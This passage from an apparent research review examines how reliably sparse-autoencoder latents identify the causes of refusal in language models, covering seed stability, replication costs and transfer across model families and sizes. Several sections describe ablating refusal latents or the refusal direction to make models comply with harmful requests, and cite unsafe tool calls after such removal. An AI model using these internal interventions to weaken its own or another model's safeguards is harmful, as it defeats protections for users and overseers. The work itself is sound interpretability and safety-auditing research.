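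The threshold matters more, because two latents with a cosine of 0.7 can still differ greatly. That cosine is far above chance, since the closest of 131,072 random directions in 4,096 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.07. But suppose the invented "dangerous request" latent from the first section has direction $(0.6, 0.8, 0, 0)$, and a latent in another dictionary has direction $(0, 0.9, 0.44, 0)$. Their cosine is 0.72, so they match at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.8. Ablating the second latent would leave the first coordinate unchanged and remove some of the "question" feature, which lies along the third coordinate.

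Another method is to run the same text through both dictionaries and correlate the latents' activations token by token. This reveals pairs that have similar directions but respond to different tokens. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari et al., 2026) reports that, in a 70-million-parameter model, the median correlation was 0.90 between latents matched by direction, and at most 0.03 between a latent and its second-best match. An auditor studying refusal should compute the correlation on harmful and harmless requests, because latents that matter for refusal may rarely be active on ordinary text.

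### How much two seeds share

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. For an MLP in Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of 131,000 latents had only 30% of their latents in common.

That figure is often quoted without its conditions. It is for an MLP, whereas most refusal studies use the residual stream. The matching rule was also stricter than usual. A latent counted as shared only if its encoder and decoder weights both matched it to the same latent in the other dictionary, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For an MLP in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, two dictionaries of 32,768 latents shared 42%. Paulo and Belrose found that about 35% of a dictionary's latents were still unique to it after they compared it with eight others.

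Overlap fell with wider dictionaries and with more latents active at once, and rose with longer training. It was higher for older SAEs that penalise the size of activations than for top-k SAEs.

Gerasimov and colleagues got higher numbers from 96 top-k SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on the residual stream of GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of them, and 10% in at most 5%. In Gemma 2 2B, the share that almost never reappeared was only 0.5% to 4.2%, depending on layer and width. In GPT-2, longer training reduced this share, which levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens.

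Public SAEs can agree more than independently trained ones would. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so repeating an audit with a second Gemma Scope SAE is not an independent replication.

Nobody has published a comparison of the 110 latents that Prakash and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B with the latents of a sparse autoencoder trained from a second seed. The table shows how many of the 110 would have a match at various match rates, two of which come from *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, discussed below.

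| Source of the rate | Share that recurs | Expected matches out of 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B, all latents | 30% | 33 |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia-160M, all latents | 42% | 46 |
| *Massive Activations*, Llama 3.1 8B, 50 most important latents | 56% | 62 |
| *Massive Activations*, Llama 3.1 8B, latents that rebuild the outsized component | 3% | 3 |

### Why causal latents may not be typical

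Latents that affect the model's output might recur more often than average. Gerasimov and colleagues compared switching off recurring latents with switching off four times as many non-recurring ones, because those are active less often. Switching off the recurring latents still did far more damage to reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Non-recurring latents also tended to respond to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11.3% for recurring latents. A latent that tracks the meaning of a request should therefore be more likely to recur.

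However, recurring latents are active on 0.44% of tokens, compared with 0.18% for latents that don't recur. Refusals are rare in ordinary training text, so refusal latents could be less stable.

Repeating the search with a different sparse autoencoder could also return ten latents per layer that have equally good scores but match none of the original ones. Yeo and colleagues' refusal latents had an average cosine of 0.23 with the refusal direction. Two latents that each have this cosine with the refusal direction, but are otherwise unrelated, have a cosine of only about $0.23^2 \approx 0.05$ with each other.

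### Massive activations

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* identifies a case where the latents that look most important under ablation are the least stable across seeds. In the middle layers of the ten models tested, huge activations on a few tokens put 70% to 99.9% of the variation along one direction, the first principal component. A top-k SAE can reconstruct this component with one well-aligned latent, or with several partly aligned latents whose other parts cancel out. Both solutions work equally well, so SAEs trained with different seeds learn different groups of latents. Ablating one latent in a group disrupts the cancellation and harms the model, which makes that latent look important.

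The study ranked latents by how much ablating each one worsened next-token prediction. In GPT-2, 3 of the top 50 had a match in another run. The share with a match was 38% for Llama 3.1 70B and 56% for Llama 3.1 8B, but 87% and 92% for the two Gemma 2 models, where the dominant component is weaker. These SAEs were fairly narrow and trained on only 5 million tokens, and the ranking measured general importance rather than importance to refusal.

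Many of Llama's 110 latents may still have no match in a different sparse autoencoder, because about 54 of them are dormant latents that activated on the start token, where Llama's massive activations occur. If 3% of those and 56% of the other 56 recurred, about 33 of the 110 would have a match. Nobody has shown that the dormant latents belong to these unstable groups, but computing each one's cosine with the first principal component would be an easy way to check.

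A simple remedy is to drop latents whose cosine with that component is at least 0.1 in absolute value. This removed only 0.7% to 3.9% of active latents, and between 77.5% and 96% of the new top 50 then recurred, without any retraining. Removing the component before training the SAE gave similar recurrence rates and better reconstruction. In Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out the first token cuts the component's share of the variation from 97% to 3%.

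### Predicting stability from one run

Training several SAEs to see which latents recur takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict recurrence from a single run. They measured six properties of each latent in Pythia-70M, including how often it is active and its crowding, which is its average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowded latents were more stable than isolated ones, although the researchers had expected the opposite.

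Ranking latents by crowding alone placed a randomly chosen stable latent above an unstable one 82% of the time. The figure was 61% for activation frequency and 87% for all six properties together. To check that crowding did not simply make accidental matches more likely, the researchers randomly rotated the second dictionary, which keeps its geometry but destroys any real correspondence. After the rotation, prediction was no better than chance.

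A predictor fitted on Pythia-70M worked nearly as well on models with 160 million and 410 million parameters. On GPT-2, it scored 77% with rescaling and 41% without, which is worse than guessing. The predictor could help an auditor decide which latents to examine first, but someone still has to fit it on several seeds, and nobody has tested it on models as large as those used in refusal studies.

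### Dictionaries of different widths

Widening a dictionary can split a broad latent into narrower ones, so a change of width might seem even more disruptive than a change of seed. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that much of this variation is compatible with a fixed set of underlying features, which they call atomic. In their theory, a dictionary of $m$ latents recovers the commonest features first. Feature $i$ is guaranteed to appear if

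$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j > m} p_j$$

where $p_i$ is how often it is active, the features are sorted from most to least common, and $C$ is a constant. The sum is the combined frequency of everything too rare to fit in the dictionary. Widening the dictionary shrinks the sum, so it should add rare features while keeping the common ones.

For two models that turn a whole text into one vector, about 73% and 69% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had a match in all five larger dictionaries, which had up to 131,072 latents. Matching by activations instead gave 60% and 66%. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions.

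This is consistent with Paulo and Belrose, because the common features can persist while the extra latents in a wide dictionary, which represent rarer things, vary from seed to seed. For refusal, it also strengthens the case for training on many harmful requests, since doing so raises $p_i$. But the value of $C$ is unknown, and neither model generates text or refuses anything, so an auditor cannot use the theory to work out how wide a dictionary they need.

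### Comparison with random dictionaries

Even a finding that holds up in several dictionaries may depend little on what the dictionaries learned, because among tens of thousands of directions, some will fit almost any purpose. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B by training SAEs with some parts kept at or near random values. In one version the decoder directions were fixed, and in a "soft-frozen" version they could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points.

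| Measure | Random baselines | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding a concept with a single latent | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact while leaving others alone | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The scores were nearly tied only when the directions could move a little. With completely fixed directions, the score for changing facts was 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for full training. So training helps, but good scores on these measures don't show that an SAE has found the model's own features.

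In a separate test with 3,200 known features, three of four SAE types recovered only 7% to 9% of them while explaining 71% of the variance. The fourth type, top-k SAEs, recovered 43%. All four mainly found the most common features, as Peng and colleagues predict.

Comparing SAEs trained with different seeds can reveal a failure that automatic descriptions don't reveal. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, many latents still received accurate descriptions, but hardly any recurred across seeds. Latents in a trained model can also have accurate descriptions without recurring. Paulo and Belrose found one that responds to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Its description scored 0.865, but its cosine similarity with the latent it was matched with in the other dictionary was only 0.10.

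The missing control for refusal is a repeat of the whole search in a soft-frozen dictionary, whose directions are near-random. Prakash and colleagues ran a random control, but it involved no search, so it cannot replace this one. If searching the soft-frozen dictionary weakened refusal just as much, most of the effect would be due to the selection method.

### Carrying an ablation to another seed

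Matching shows that two latents look alike. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested whether ablating them also has the same effect. The experiments used vision models, which turn images into vectors. Li ablated a latent, separately ablated its match from another seed, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the change caused by ablating the original latent.

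| Model and layer | Latents | Pairs that passed, of 2,560 | Pass rate when both cosines exceeded 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 89% |

In these three settings, only pairs whose encoder and decoder cosines both exceeded 0.7 passed. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches or used a second SAE with random directions. Cosines above 0.7 therefore look necessary but not sufficient for a pair to pass.

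A formula for the difference between the two ablations at the edited layer explains why:

$$\epsilon = 1 + s^2 - 2sc\rho$$

Here $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the cosine between the latents' activations across tokens, and $s$ is the ratio of their activation sizes. Li predicted a pass when $\epsilon$ was at most 0.25, and was wrong on only 23 to 34 pairs per setting. For any $c$ and $\rho$, the smallest possible $\epsilon$ is $1 - (c\rho)^2$. With $c = 0.7$, $\epsilon$ is at least 0.51, even if the two latents activate in perfect proportion. For $\epsilon$ to reach 0.25, $c\rho$ must be at least 0.87. An auditor who wants the same ablation effect should use a decoder cosine threshold well above 0.7.

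The evidence from language models is more limited. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* used latents to switch a model between "is" and "are". Latents matched across seeds had success rates within half a percentage point of each other, although the rates were often low.

Changing the type of SAE may matter more than changing the seed. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ablated latents that respond to a single vocabulary item. On the same base model, latents from Gemma Scope and from a batch top-k SAE had a clear causal role, while those from Llama Scope were locally redundant. After an ablation in Llama Scope, the token returned to within twice its original rank 96% to 98% of the time. Some of the difference between Gemma and Llama in Prakash and colleagues' results could therefore come from the SAEs.

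### What has to be stable

Latents that don't recur across seeds may still cover a stable region of the activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues showed this in a toy model where 20 features shared a two-dimensional subspace. Each seed divided the subspace differently, so the subspace recurred even though individual latents rarely did. In GPT-2, the non-recurring latents also covered similar regions in each seed, but the effective size of that region was 450 to 500 of the model's 768 dimensions, which is too broad for an auditor to learn anything about refusal from it.

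A useful test would compare only the causal latents. Ten latents in one layer of Llama span at most 10 of 4,096 dimensions, so by chance they would capture about 0.24% of the squared length of another set's vectors. The auditor should first remove the refusal direction from both sets, because the search selected both for their similarity to it.

Even when subspaces agree, an ablation may not replicate. When Li replaced each latent with a weighted sum of all the latents in the second dictionary, the number of passes rose only from 304 to 345, 1,057 to 1,104 and 1,790 to 1,852.

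How much it matters that latents differ between dictionaries depends on the claim. A developer who monitors certain latents in deployment keeps using the same dictionary, so the monitor only has to work on new prompts. A claim that refusal passes through a particular subspace holds up only if other dictionaries recover that subspace, but the refusal direction already supports this kind of claim without an SAE. If every dictionary yields some set of latents whose ablation weakens refusal, that supports the search method but is little evidence of which concepts the model uses. Claims that a refusal depends on legal reasoning, or that it involves 110 latents, hold up only if the individual latents recur across dictionaries.

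### A replication and its cost

A reasonable replication would have four steps:

1. Train two more dictionaries with new seeds and reshuffled data, plus one soft-frozen dictionary.
2. Fix the search rules in advance, then repeat the entire search in each dictionary.
3. Match the causal latents by direction and by activation, report the results at several thresholds, and separate out latents aligned with the first principal component.
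4. Ablate the matched latents and compare the responses prompt by prompt. Two unrelated ablations that each succeed on 70% of prompts would agree on 58% of them by chance.

If all four dictionaries, including the original, train on activations from one run of the model, the cost relative to a single dictionary is

$$\frac{1 + 4\tau}{1 + \tau}$$

where $\tau$ is the compute for training one dictionary across the chosen layers, divided by the compute for running the model. The search adds little. The estimates below use the same arithmetic as the section on training costs.

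| Audit | $\tau$ | Cost of replication, including the original audit |
|---|---|---|
| One layer of the assumed trillion-parameter model, 65,536 latents | 0.09 | 1.2 times |
| Eleven layers of Llama 3.1 8B, 32,768 latents | 1.1 | 2.6 times |
| All 60 layers of the assumed trillion-parameter model, 65,536 latents | 5.5 | 3.5 times |

Running the model separately for each dictionary would bring the figure to 4. So replication takes surprisingly little compute for a single layer of a very large model.

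Repeating the audit multiplies the compute by much more if the auditor started with a public SAE and only had to run the search. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100 GPU to train each SAE on 500 million tokens. At that rate, training three new SAEs for each of eleven Llama layers, 33 in all, would take about 400 GPU-hours, while the original search should take less than one GPU-hour by the earlier estimates. An auditor without that much compute could repeat the audit on just the layer where ablation has the largest effect, which would take about 36 GPU-hours.

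## Testing whether findings carry over to other model sizes and families

Repeating an audit with a second dictionary shows whether a finding depends on the SAE. But readers of an audit often care about a different model, usually a larger or newer one. The latents, the mechanism and the audit procedure might each carry over to that model, but each needs separate evidence that it does.

| What might carry over | Evidence needed |
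|---|---|
| The same latents | A way to pair latents across the two models, and ablations showing that paired latents have similar effects on the same prompts |
| The same mechanism | Interventions on each step between request and refusal, with similar effects in both models |
| The same procedure | A search, with its rules fixed in advance, that finds causal latents in the new model and beats random latents |

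A search procedure can carry over to another model when the latents and the mechanism do not. For example, the same search could find effective latents in two models even if one refuses because of violent vocabulary and the other because of legal terms.

Pairing latents is harder across models than across seeds. Comparing decoder directions requires vectors of the same length, but Gemma 2 2B's have 2,304 numbers and Llama 3.1 8B's have 4,096. Even when the lengths match, the tenth number in one model does not correspond to the tenth in another. Researchers therefore have to compare when latents are active on the same text, or train one dictionary for several models.

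### Why Gemma and Llama gave such different results

When Prakash and colleagues ablated only the latents that the factorization machine had added, they reversed refusal in 330 of 372 cases on Llama but in only 8 on Gemma. In Llama, the ablation also switched off 12% of the active latents from the earlier search, on average, and cut the activity of the rest by 81%. In Gemma, it switched off 3% and did not weaken the others. The researchers suggest that Gemma's mechanism is more diffuse.

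Size or family might explain the contrast, but so might several features of the experiment.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE suite | Gemma Scope | Llama Scope |
| Latents per layer | 65K | 128K |
| Layer that supplied the refusal direction | 16 | 13 |
| Most candidates per layer in the earlier search | 200 | 10 |
| Latents after the earlier search | 2,538 | 110 |
| Latents after the factorization machine | 2,702 | 556 |

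(The Llama width is an inference from the numbering of the latents that Prakash and colleagues list, which runs too high for a 32K dictionary.)

The most serious problem is the difference in candidate limits. With only ten candidates per layer, the earlier search in Llama left many latents near the refusal direction for the factorization machine to find. If the final totals include the earlier latents, the factorization machine supplied 80% of Llama's total but only 6% of Gemma's, so ablating the added latents alone was a much bigger intervention in Llama. Searching two identical models with such different limits could produce a similar contrast.

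The percentages also seem to have different denominators. Llama's 372 cases match the number of prompts on which an earlier ablation had already succeeded, so they were probably easier than average. The equivalent number for Gemma is 103, which would make its 8 successes 8%. The paper gives 3%, which implies a denominator of roughly 270. Out of all 861 prompts, the figures would be 38% for Llama and 1% for Gemma, so there is still a real difference between the models, but its cause is unknown.

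A better comparison would use the same candidate limit and add Gemma 2 9B, which has public SAEs at every layer. Comparing it with Gemma 2 2B would test the effect of size within one family. Llama 3.1 8B is nearly the same size as Gemma 2 9B, so comparing those two would test the effect of family, although their SAE suites would also differ.

### The same procedure on different models

There is fairly good evidence that a procedure can carry over, at least for detecting harm. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of unsafe inputs on six models with 1.5 to 26 billion parameters. The detectors learn only from safe inputs. They group these inputs by their SAE latents, keep a small subset of the latents, and flag any new input that fits its nearest group poorly. One version keeps the latents that are active most often,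 and the other learns which to keep.

The scores below are AUROC, the chance that a method rates a random unsafe input as more suspicious than a random safe one. Guessing would score 0.5. The last column gives the scores for a linear probe trained on labelled unsafe examples.

| Model | Most frequent latents | Learned choice of latents | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.762 | 0.794 | 0.982 |
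| Ministral 8B | 0.914 | 0.896 | 0.993 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.937 | 0.912 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.915 | 0.917 | 0.993 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.900 | 0.919 | 0.990 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.856 | 0.904 | 0.983 |

The detectors work on all six models, and their scores do not keep rising with model size beyond 8 billion parameters. The smallest model has the lowest scores, but the probe's score of 0.982 on that model shows that the model's activations separate safe from unsafe inputs. The study tests only correlation, because Chen and colleagues did not ablate latents to see whether refusals changed. Each model had its own SAE, so the results cannot show that the models share latents.

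Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, combined correlation with some causal tests. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B in eight languages. At every layer, they picked the five latents whose activity best predicted a harmful response and the five that best predicted a safe one. On English prompts, the harm latents were most informative at layer 19 of Llama's 32, layer 21 of Qwen's 28 and layer 40 of Gemma's 42. The harm signal usually peaked at an earlier layer than the safe signal in Llama and Qwen, but at a later one in Gemma.

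To test causality on Hindi prompts, they ablated the five harm latents at one layer of each model. Harmful responses fell in all three models, so the procedure carried over, but the side effects differed. Llama and Qwen answered in Hindi much less consistently, while Gemma mostly kept to Hindi. The share of fully fluent answers was 76% for Llama, 79% for Qwen and 95% for Gemma.

Upadhyaya and Sikdar say the differences depend on architecture, but that they cannot establish why. A plausible reason is the choice of SAEs. The researchers trained their own for Llama and Qwen but used Gemma Scope for Gemma, so Gemma, the model that stands out, is also the only one with a different kind of SAE. They also fed the models the edited reconstruction without the error term, so a more accurate SAE would give more fluent answers whatever the model.

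### One dictionary for several models

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a single dictionary for four base models with about 1 billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four share one list of latents. The shared dictionary kept 96.6% of the explained variance that separate SAEs achieved. For 88 of the 90 latents they examined, a single description fitted all four models.

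What the latents do was less similar across models. Ognev and colleagues scored each latent on how well it reflects the model's input and how strongly it affects the output, then correlated the scores between models. The correlations were 0.52 for input and 0.48 for output. The output correlation suggests that a latent's score in one model accounts for only about a quarter (0.48²) of the variation in another. In their steering examples, the same latent pushed all four models towards the same concept, but they do not claim that its causal effects are equivalent. Training also produces some of the agreement, because it requires each model's latent activations to help reconstruct the other models' activations. Ognev and colleagues did not test refusal.

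In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) translated activations from several models into a common space and trained an SAE there, rather than starting with a shared dictionary. They defined the space using four models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, then added a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model without changing the SAE. When two models processed the same text, about 24 of the 32 active latents were the same, far more than expected by chance.

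A "refusal" probe trained on the first four models also worked on OLMo, with an AUROC of 0.970. But the probe learned to separate harmful prompts from benign ones, and the OLMo model was a base model without chat training. The result therefore shows that the models represent harmful requests similarly, not that they refuse for the same reason. Kim and colleagues had also screened out models that aligned poorly. Those that passed scored at least 90% on a matching test and those that failed scored at most 5%, so some pairs of models evidently share little that a linear map can capture.

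Two other studies support the idea that models share features, though neither tested refusal. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) found a correlational result: sparse features often agree across models more closely than the dense vectors they come from. In *Less is Enough*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) used SAE latents to find gaps in training data and generated examples to fill them. Gaps identified using one model could guide training data for another across the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Because this experiment changed only the training data, it doesn't show what ablating the latents would do.

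### A reference atlas for new models

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) provides the most direct causal evidence on shared refusal latents. The atlas is a dictionary of 65,536 latents trained on several models at once. To add a new model, an auditor keeps the dictionary fixed and fits only a decoder, which gives each existing latent a direction in that model. Labels from the original models can then carry over to the new model.

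Wu and Che used five chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained one atlas without Mistral and another without Qwen, then attached the left-out model to each. They picked latents that distinguish the start of a refusal from the start of a compliant answer and amplified them in that model. On 100 harmful prompts, refusals rose from 28% to 58% in Mistral and from 74% to 98% in Qwen. Neither model refused any of 100 harmless prompts.

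This shows that latents learned from other models can control refusal in a new one but, as with other steering results, not that the new model normally uses them. Wu and Che present the test as a side check and do not report the matching ablation, which would show how much of the model's ordinary refusal depends on these latents.

The atlas computes its latents' activations from the four reference models, not from the new model. If the reference models represent a prompt as dangerous and the new model does not, the "danger" latent is still active. An auditor therefore has to check the new model's behaviour or intervene on that model before drawing a conclusion. Computing the activations also requires running all four reference models on every prompt.

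How much the atlas captures depends on which models it was trained on. Replacing Qwen's activations with the atlas's reconstruction disturbed Qwen's next-token predictions about seven times as much when the atlas was trained without Qwen as when Qwen was included. The atlas trained without Qwen left 73% of the variance in Qwen's activations unexplained.

Part of Qwen's refusal behaviour was in that unexplained remainder. Wu and Che trained a second SAE on it and found latents for political framing, including emergency powers and media suspension. Suppressing them lowered Qwen's refusal rate on a set of political prompts from 100% to 64% and hardly changed its answers on unrelated topics. So Qwen has both shared latents that can raise refusal and additional ones that the reference models do not provide. This result depends on which four reference models were used, and a different set might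 have covered the political latents too.

### Evidence against a shared mechanism

Similar representations can lead to different behaviour because later layers may use them differently. Kim and colleagues tested this by translating an activation from halfway through one model and inserting it into another, whose remaining layers then produced the next token. That token matched the second model's own prediction 72% to 88% of the time. When asked which model it was, a Llama–Qwen combination answered as whichever model supplied the later layers. Two models could therefore both represent a request as harmful and still differ in whether they refuse it.

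*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) reports a difference of this kind for the refusal direction, without using an SAE. In all the tested models, which can call external tools, a weaker refusal signal predicted an unsafe tool call, with scores from 0.76 to 0.86 on the same scale as AUROC. However, removing the direction made Command-R refuse fewer harmful prompts, with a weaker effect in Mistral and Llama, but made Qwen and Gemma refuse more. Adding it made Qwen and Llama refuse benign prompts but had no effect in Mistral or Gemma.

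In this case, the correlation carries over but the causal effect does not. This is hard to reconcile with Arditi and colleagues' results, which included models from the Qwen and Gemma families. Differences in the model versions or in how the direction was extracted may explain the disagreement. Either way, an auditor should repeat the intervention on a new model even if the same correlation appears there.

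The location of refusal also varies between model families. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) looked for the attention heads, the parallel units within an attention module, that contribute most to a common refusal direction. It found them in the last fifth of the model in Llama and Qwen, but spread from 12% to 60% of the way through Gemma. Upadhyaya and Sikdar found Gemma's most informative latents much later than this range. Both results may be right, since the two studies measure different things. However, an auditor with an SAE for only one layer cannot assume that the best layer in one family will be the best in another.

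*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusal and compliance were more stable within model families than across them, over several generations and sizes. This gives some reason to expect more similarity within a family, but the evidence is only behavioural, so it does not settle the causal question.

On present evidence, the procedure carries over best. There is also good evidence that models that align well share representations of harm, but only weak evidence for a shared refusal mechanism. Joad and colleagues do not claim that their core of refusal latents exists in models with 70 billion parameters or more, where extra redundancy might separate directions that act alike in smaller models.

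### A design that isolates size

Comparing two models cannot establish a trend with size, because any difference between them will look like one. Five sizes are much better, since if size had no effect, the five results would fall in increasing order only 1 time in 120. The models should all come from one family and share a training recipe, so that the developer, architecture and safety training vary as little as possible.

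*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) is a good template for such a study, although its subject is planning. Hanna and Ameisen gave five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, sentences in which choosing between "a" and "an" requires knowing a later word. They decomposed each model's MLPs with transcoders instead of SAEs, then ablated the units that represented the planned word where the model had succeeded and amplified them where it had failed.

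Only the 14-billion-parameter model consistently chose "an" correctly, but amplifying the planning units also helped the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which already had a partial version of the mechanism. From their behaviour alone, these smaller models would have seemed not to plan. Similarly, a small model that often fails to refuse might have the same mechanism as a larger one but activate it less reliably.

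For refusal, the outcome should be the causal effect of the latents, adjusted for how easily refusal breaks in each model. Let $F$ be the share of refused prompts with which the model complies after an ablation. An auditor could report

$$E = \frac{F_{\text{latents}} - F_{\text{random}}}{F_{\text{direction}} - F_{\text{random}}}$$

where the subscripts mean ablating the chosen latents, random latents from the same candidate pool, or the refusal direction. Suppose that for a small model these shares are 60%, 5% and 90%, and for a large one 40%, 5% and 60%. The latents' raw effect falls by a third, but $E$ stays at about 0.64. The large model's refusals are harder to break by either method, and the latents account for the same portion of what the direction can do. The ratio is useful only where removing the direction clearly works.

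The auditor also needs to test every model on the same prompts, using only those that all the models refuse before the ablation. This favours prompts that are easy to refuse, so the auditor should also report results for each model's full set of refusals. The answers should be judged with a harm classifier, because style can change with size. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that apologies or expressions of regret appeared in 14% of refusals by Qwen3 8B but 61% of those by Qwen3 32B. An auditor who relied on phrase matching, or on a score based on the first word, could mistake that difference for a change in the mechanism.

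Larger models usually have more layers and longer vectors, so an auditor cannot hold both constant while changing the size. The auditor can instead compare layers at the same relative depth and match the dictionaries. Such controls can change the conclusion. Bangachev and colleagues discuss earlier work in which stronger models seemed more alike, but adjusting for width and depth removed the trend on some measures.

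Matching the dictionaries across model sizes is also awkward. Gemma 3 has the most model sizes with public SAEs at every layer, and the table shows how many latents each dictionary has per residual-stream dimension.

| Gemma 3 model | Layers | Vector length | Ratio with 16,384 latents | Ratio with 262,144 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 18 | 640 | 26 | 410 |
| 1B | 26 | 1,152 | 14 | 228 |
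| 4B | 34 | 2,560 | 6 | 102 |
| 12B | 48 | 3,840 | 4 | 68 |
| 27B | 62 | 5,376 | 3 | 49 |

If the number of latents is fixed, larger models get a dictionary that is smaller relative to their size. An auditor should therefore run the whole series at both widths. If the trend has the same direction at both, dictionary width is a less likely explanation. Sparsity should also match across models. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) notes that the versions with 10 to 20 and with 60 to 150 active latents cover every layer, while the middle setting covers only some.

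*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) used matched settings from this suite to run the same analysis of latent labels on the 1-, 12- and 27-billion-parameter models, with 16,384 latents, of which 10 to 20 were active. It then repeated the analysis on Llama 3.1 8B. The main pattern held in all four models, but the study did not test what causes refusal.

Models within one family can differ in more than size. Google trained the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on 2 trillion tokens and the 27-billion-parameter one on 14 trillion, so a trend across the series could come from the amount of data. Testing a second family would help, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) lists public transcoders that would allow the same test in Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, and Qwen3, from 1.7 to 14 billion. The *Qwen-Scope* SAEs are less suitable for isolating the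 effect of size. Those for Qwen3.5 come from base models at 2 and 9 billion parameters but from a chat model at 27 billion, so size and chat training change together.

The full Gemma 3 series stops at 27 billion parameters. Goodfire's SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B allow one comparison at a larger size, but they cover only one layer each, and the two Llama versions had different chat training. Nobody appears to have published a comparison across the five Gemma 3 models, although it would take little compute. Testing 100 latents in each model, with 861 prompts and 256-token answers, would take under 2 GPU-hours in total by the formula in the section on search costs, or perhaps ten times that in practice.

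### Mixture-of-experts models

The size of a mixture-of-experts model can mean its total parameters or the parameters it uses per token. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model uses so few of its parameters per token that comparing it with a dense 27-billion-parameter model would reveal little about the effect of scale. Comparing it with Qwen3 1.7B would be more useful because the two models' residual-stream vectors have the same length. *Qwen-Scope* includes SAEs for both with 32K latents and 50 active per token. The larger model has 48 layers instead of 28 and many more parameters in its experts. The SAEs were trained on the base models, so an auditor would first have to check how well they reconstruct the chat models' activations on harmful prompts.

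Mixture-of-experts models also complicate the causal tests. In each layer, a router chooses which experts process a token. Ablating a latent can change that choice in later layers, which may alter the response abruptly. Attribution can miss this because its gradient treats the chosen experts as fixed. An auditor should record whether the chosen experts change after an ablation, and confirm attribution scores with ablations more often than in a dense model.

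Chen and colleagues found that SAE latents can help detect unsafe inputs to gpt-oss 20B, a mixture-of-experts reasoning model. No published study appears to have tested which latents cause the model's refusals.

### Refusals that develop over many tokens

Most refusal studies extract the refusal direction from the end of the prompt and score the start of the answer. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens in between. It can start working on the request, detect a problem and then refuse, so the refusal may not be decided at any single token.

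Testing a latent at only one reasoning step could mislead. For example, if a model reasons in 50 steps and has a 5% chance of deciding to refuse at each one, it refuses $1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%$ of the time. If ablating the latent halves that chance at every step, the refusal rate falls to $1 - 0.975^{50} \approx 72\%$. A researcher who looked at only one step would see a change from 5% to 2.5% and might dismiss the latent as unimportant. Real steps are not independent, but the same problem can arise whenever a model has several opportunities to refuse.

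Wu and Che studied planted behaviours, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand. Suppressing the relevant latents while the model wrote its answer eliminated the behaviour, but suppressing them only while it read the prompt had no effect, even at four times the strength.

Agents can also cause harm through their actions, which an audit that scored only written responses would miss. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, removing the refusal direction made models in some families call tools more often and models in others less often, with changes of roughly 5 to 22 percentage points. Of the calls made after the removal, 64% to 78% were unsafe.

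Some Qwen3 models can run with reasoning on or off, so an auditor can test the effect of reasoning while keeping the weights, dictionary and prompts the same. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, turning reasoning on for Qwen3 32B reduced the share of refusals without an explanation from 18% to 9% and raised the share that appealed to ethics from 75% to 83%. But across all four pairs of standard and reasoning models, these features of refusals differed by an average of only 2 percentage points. To find out whether the causes of refusal also change, an auditor could ablate the same latents separately during the prompt, the reasoning and the final answer, and sample several complete responses to each prompt.

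## How AI developers have used these features to audit their largest models

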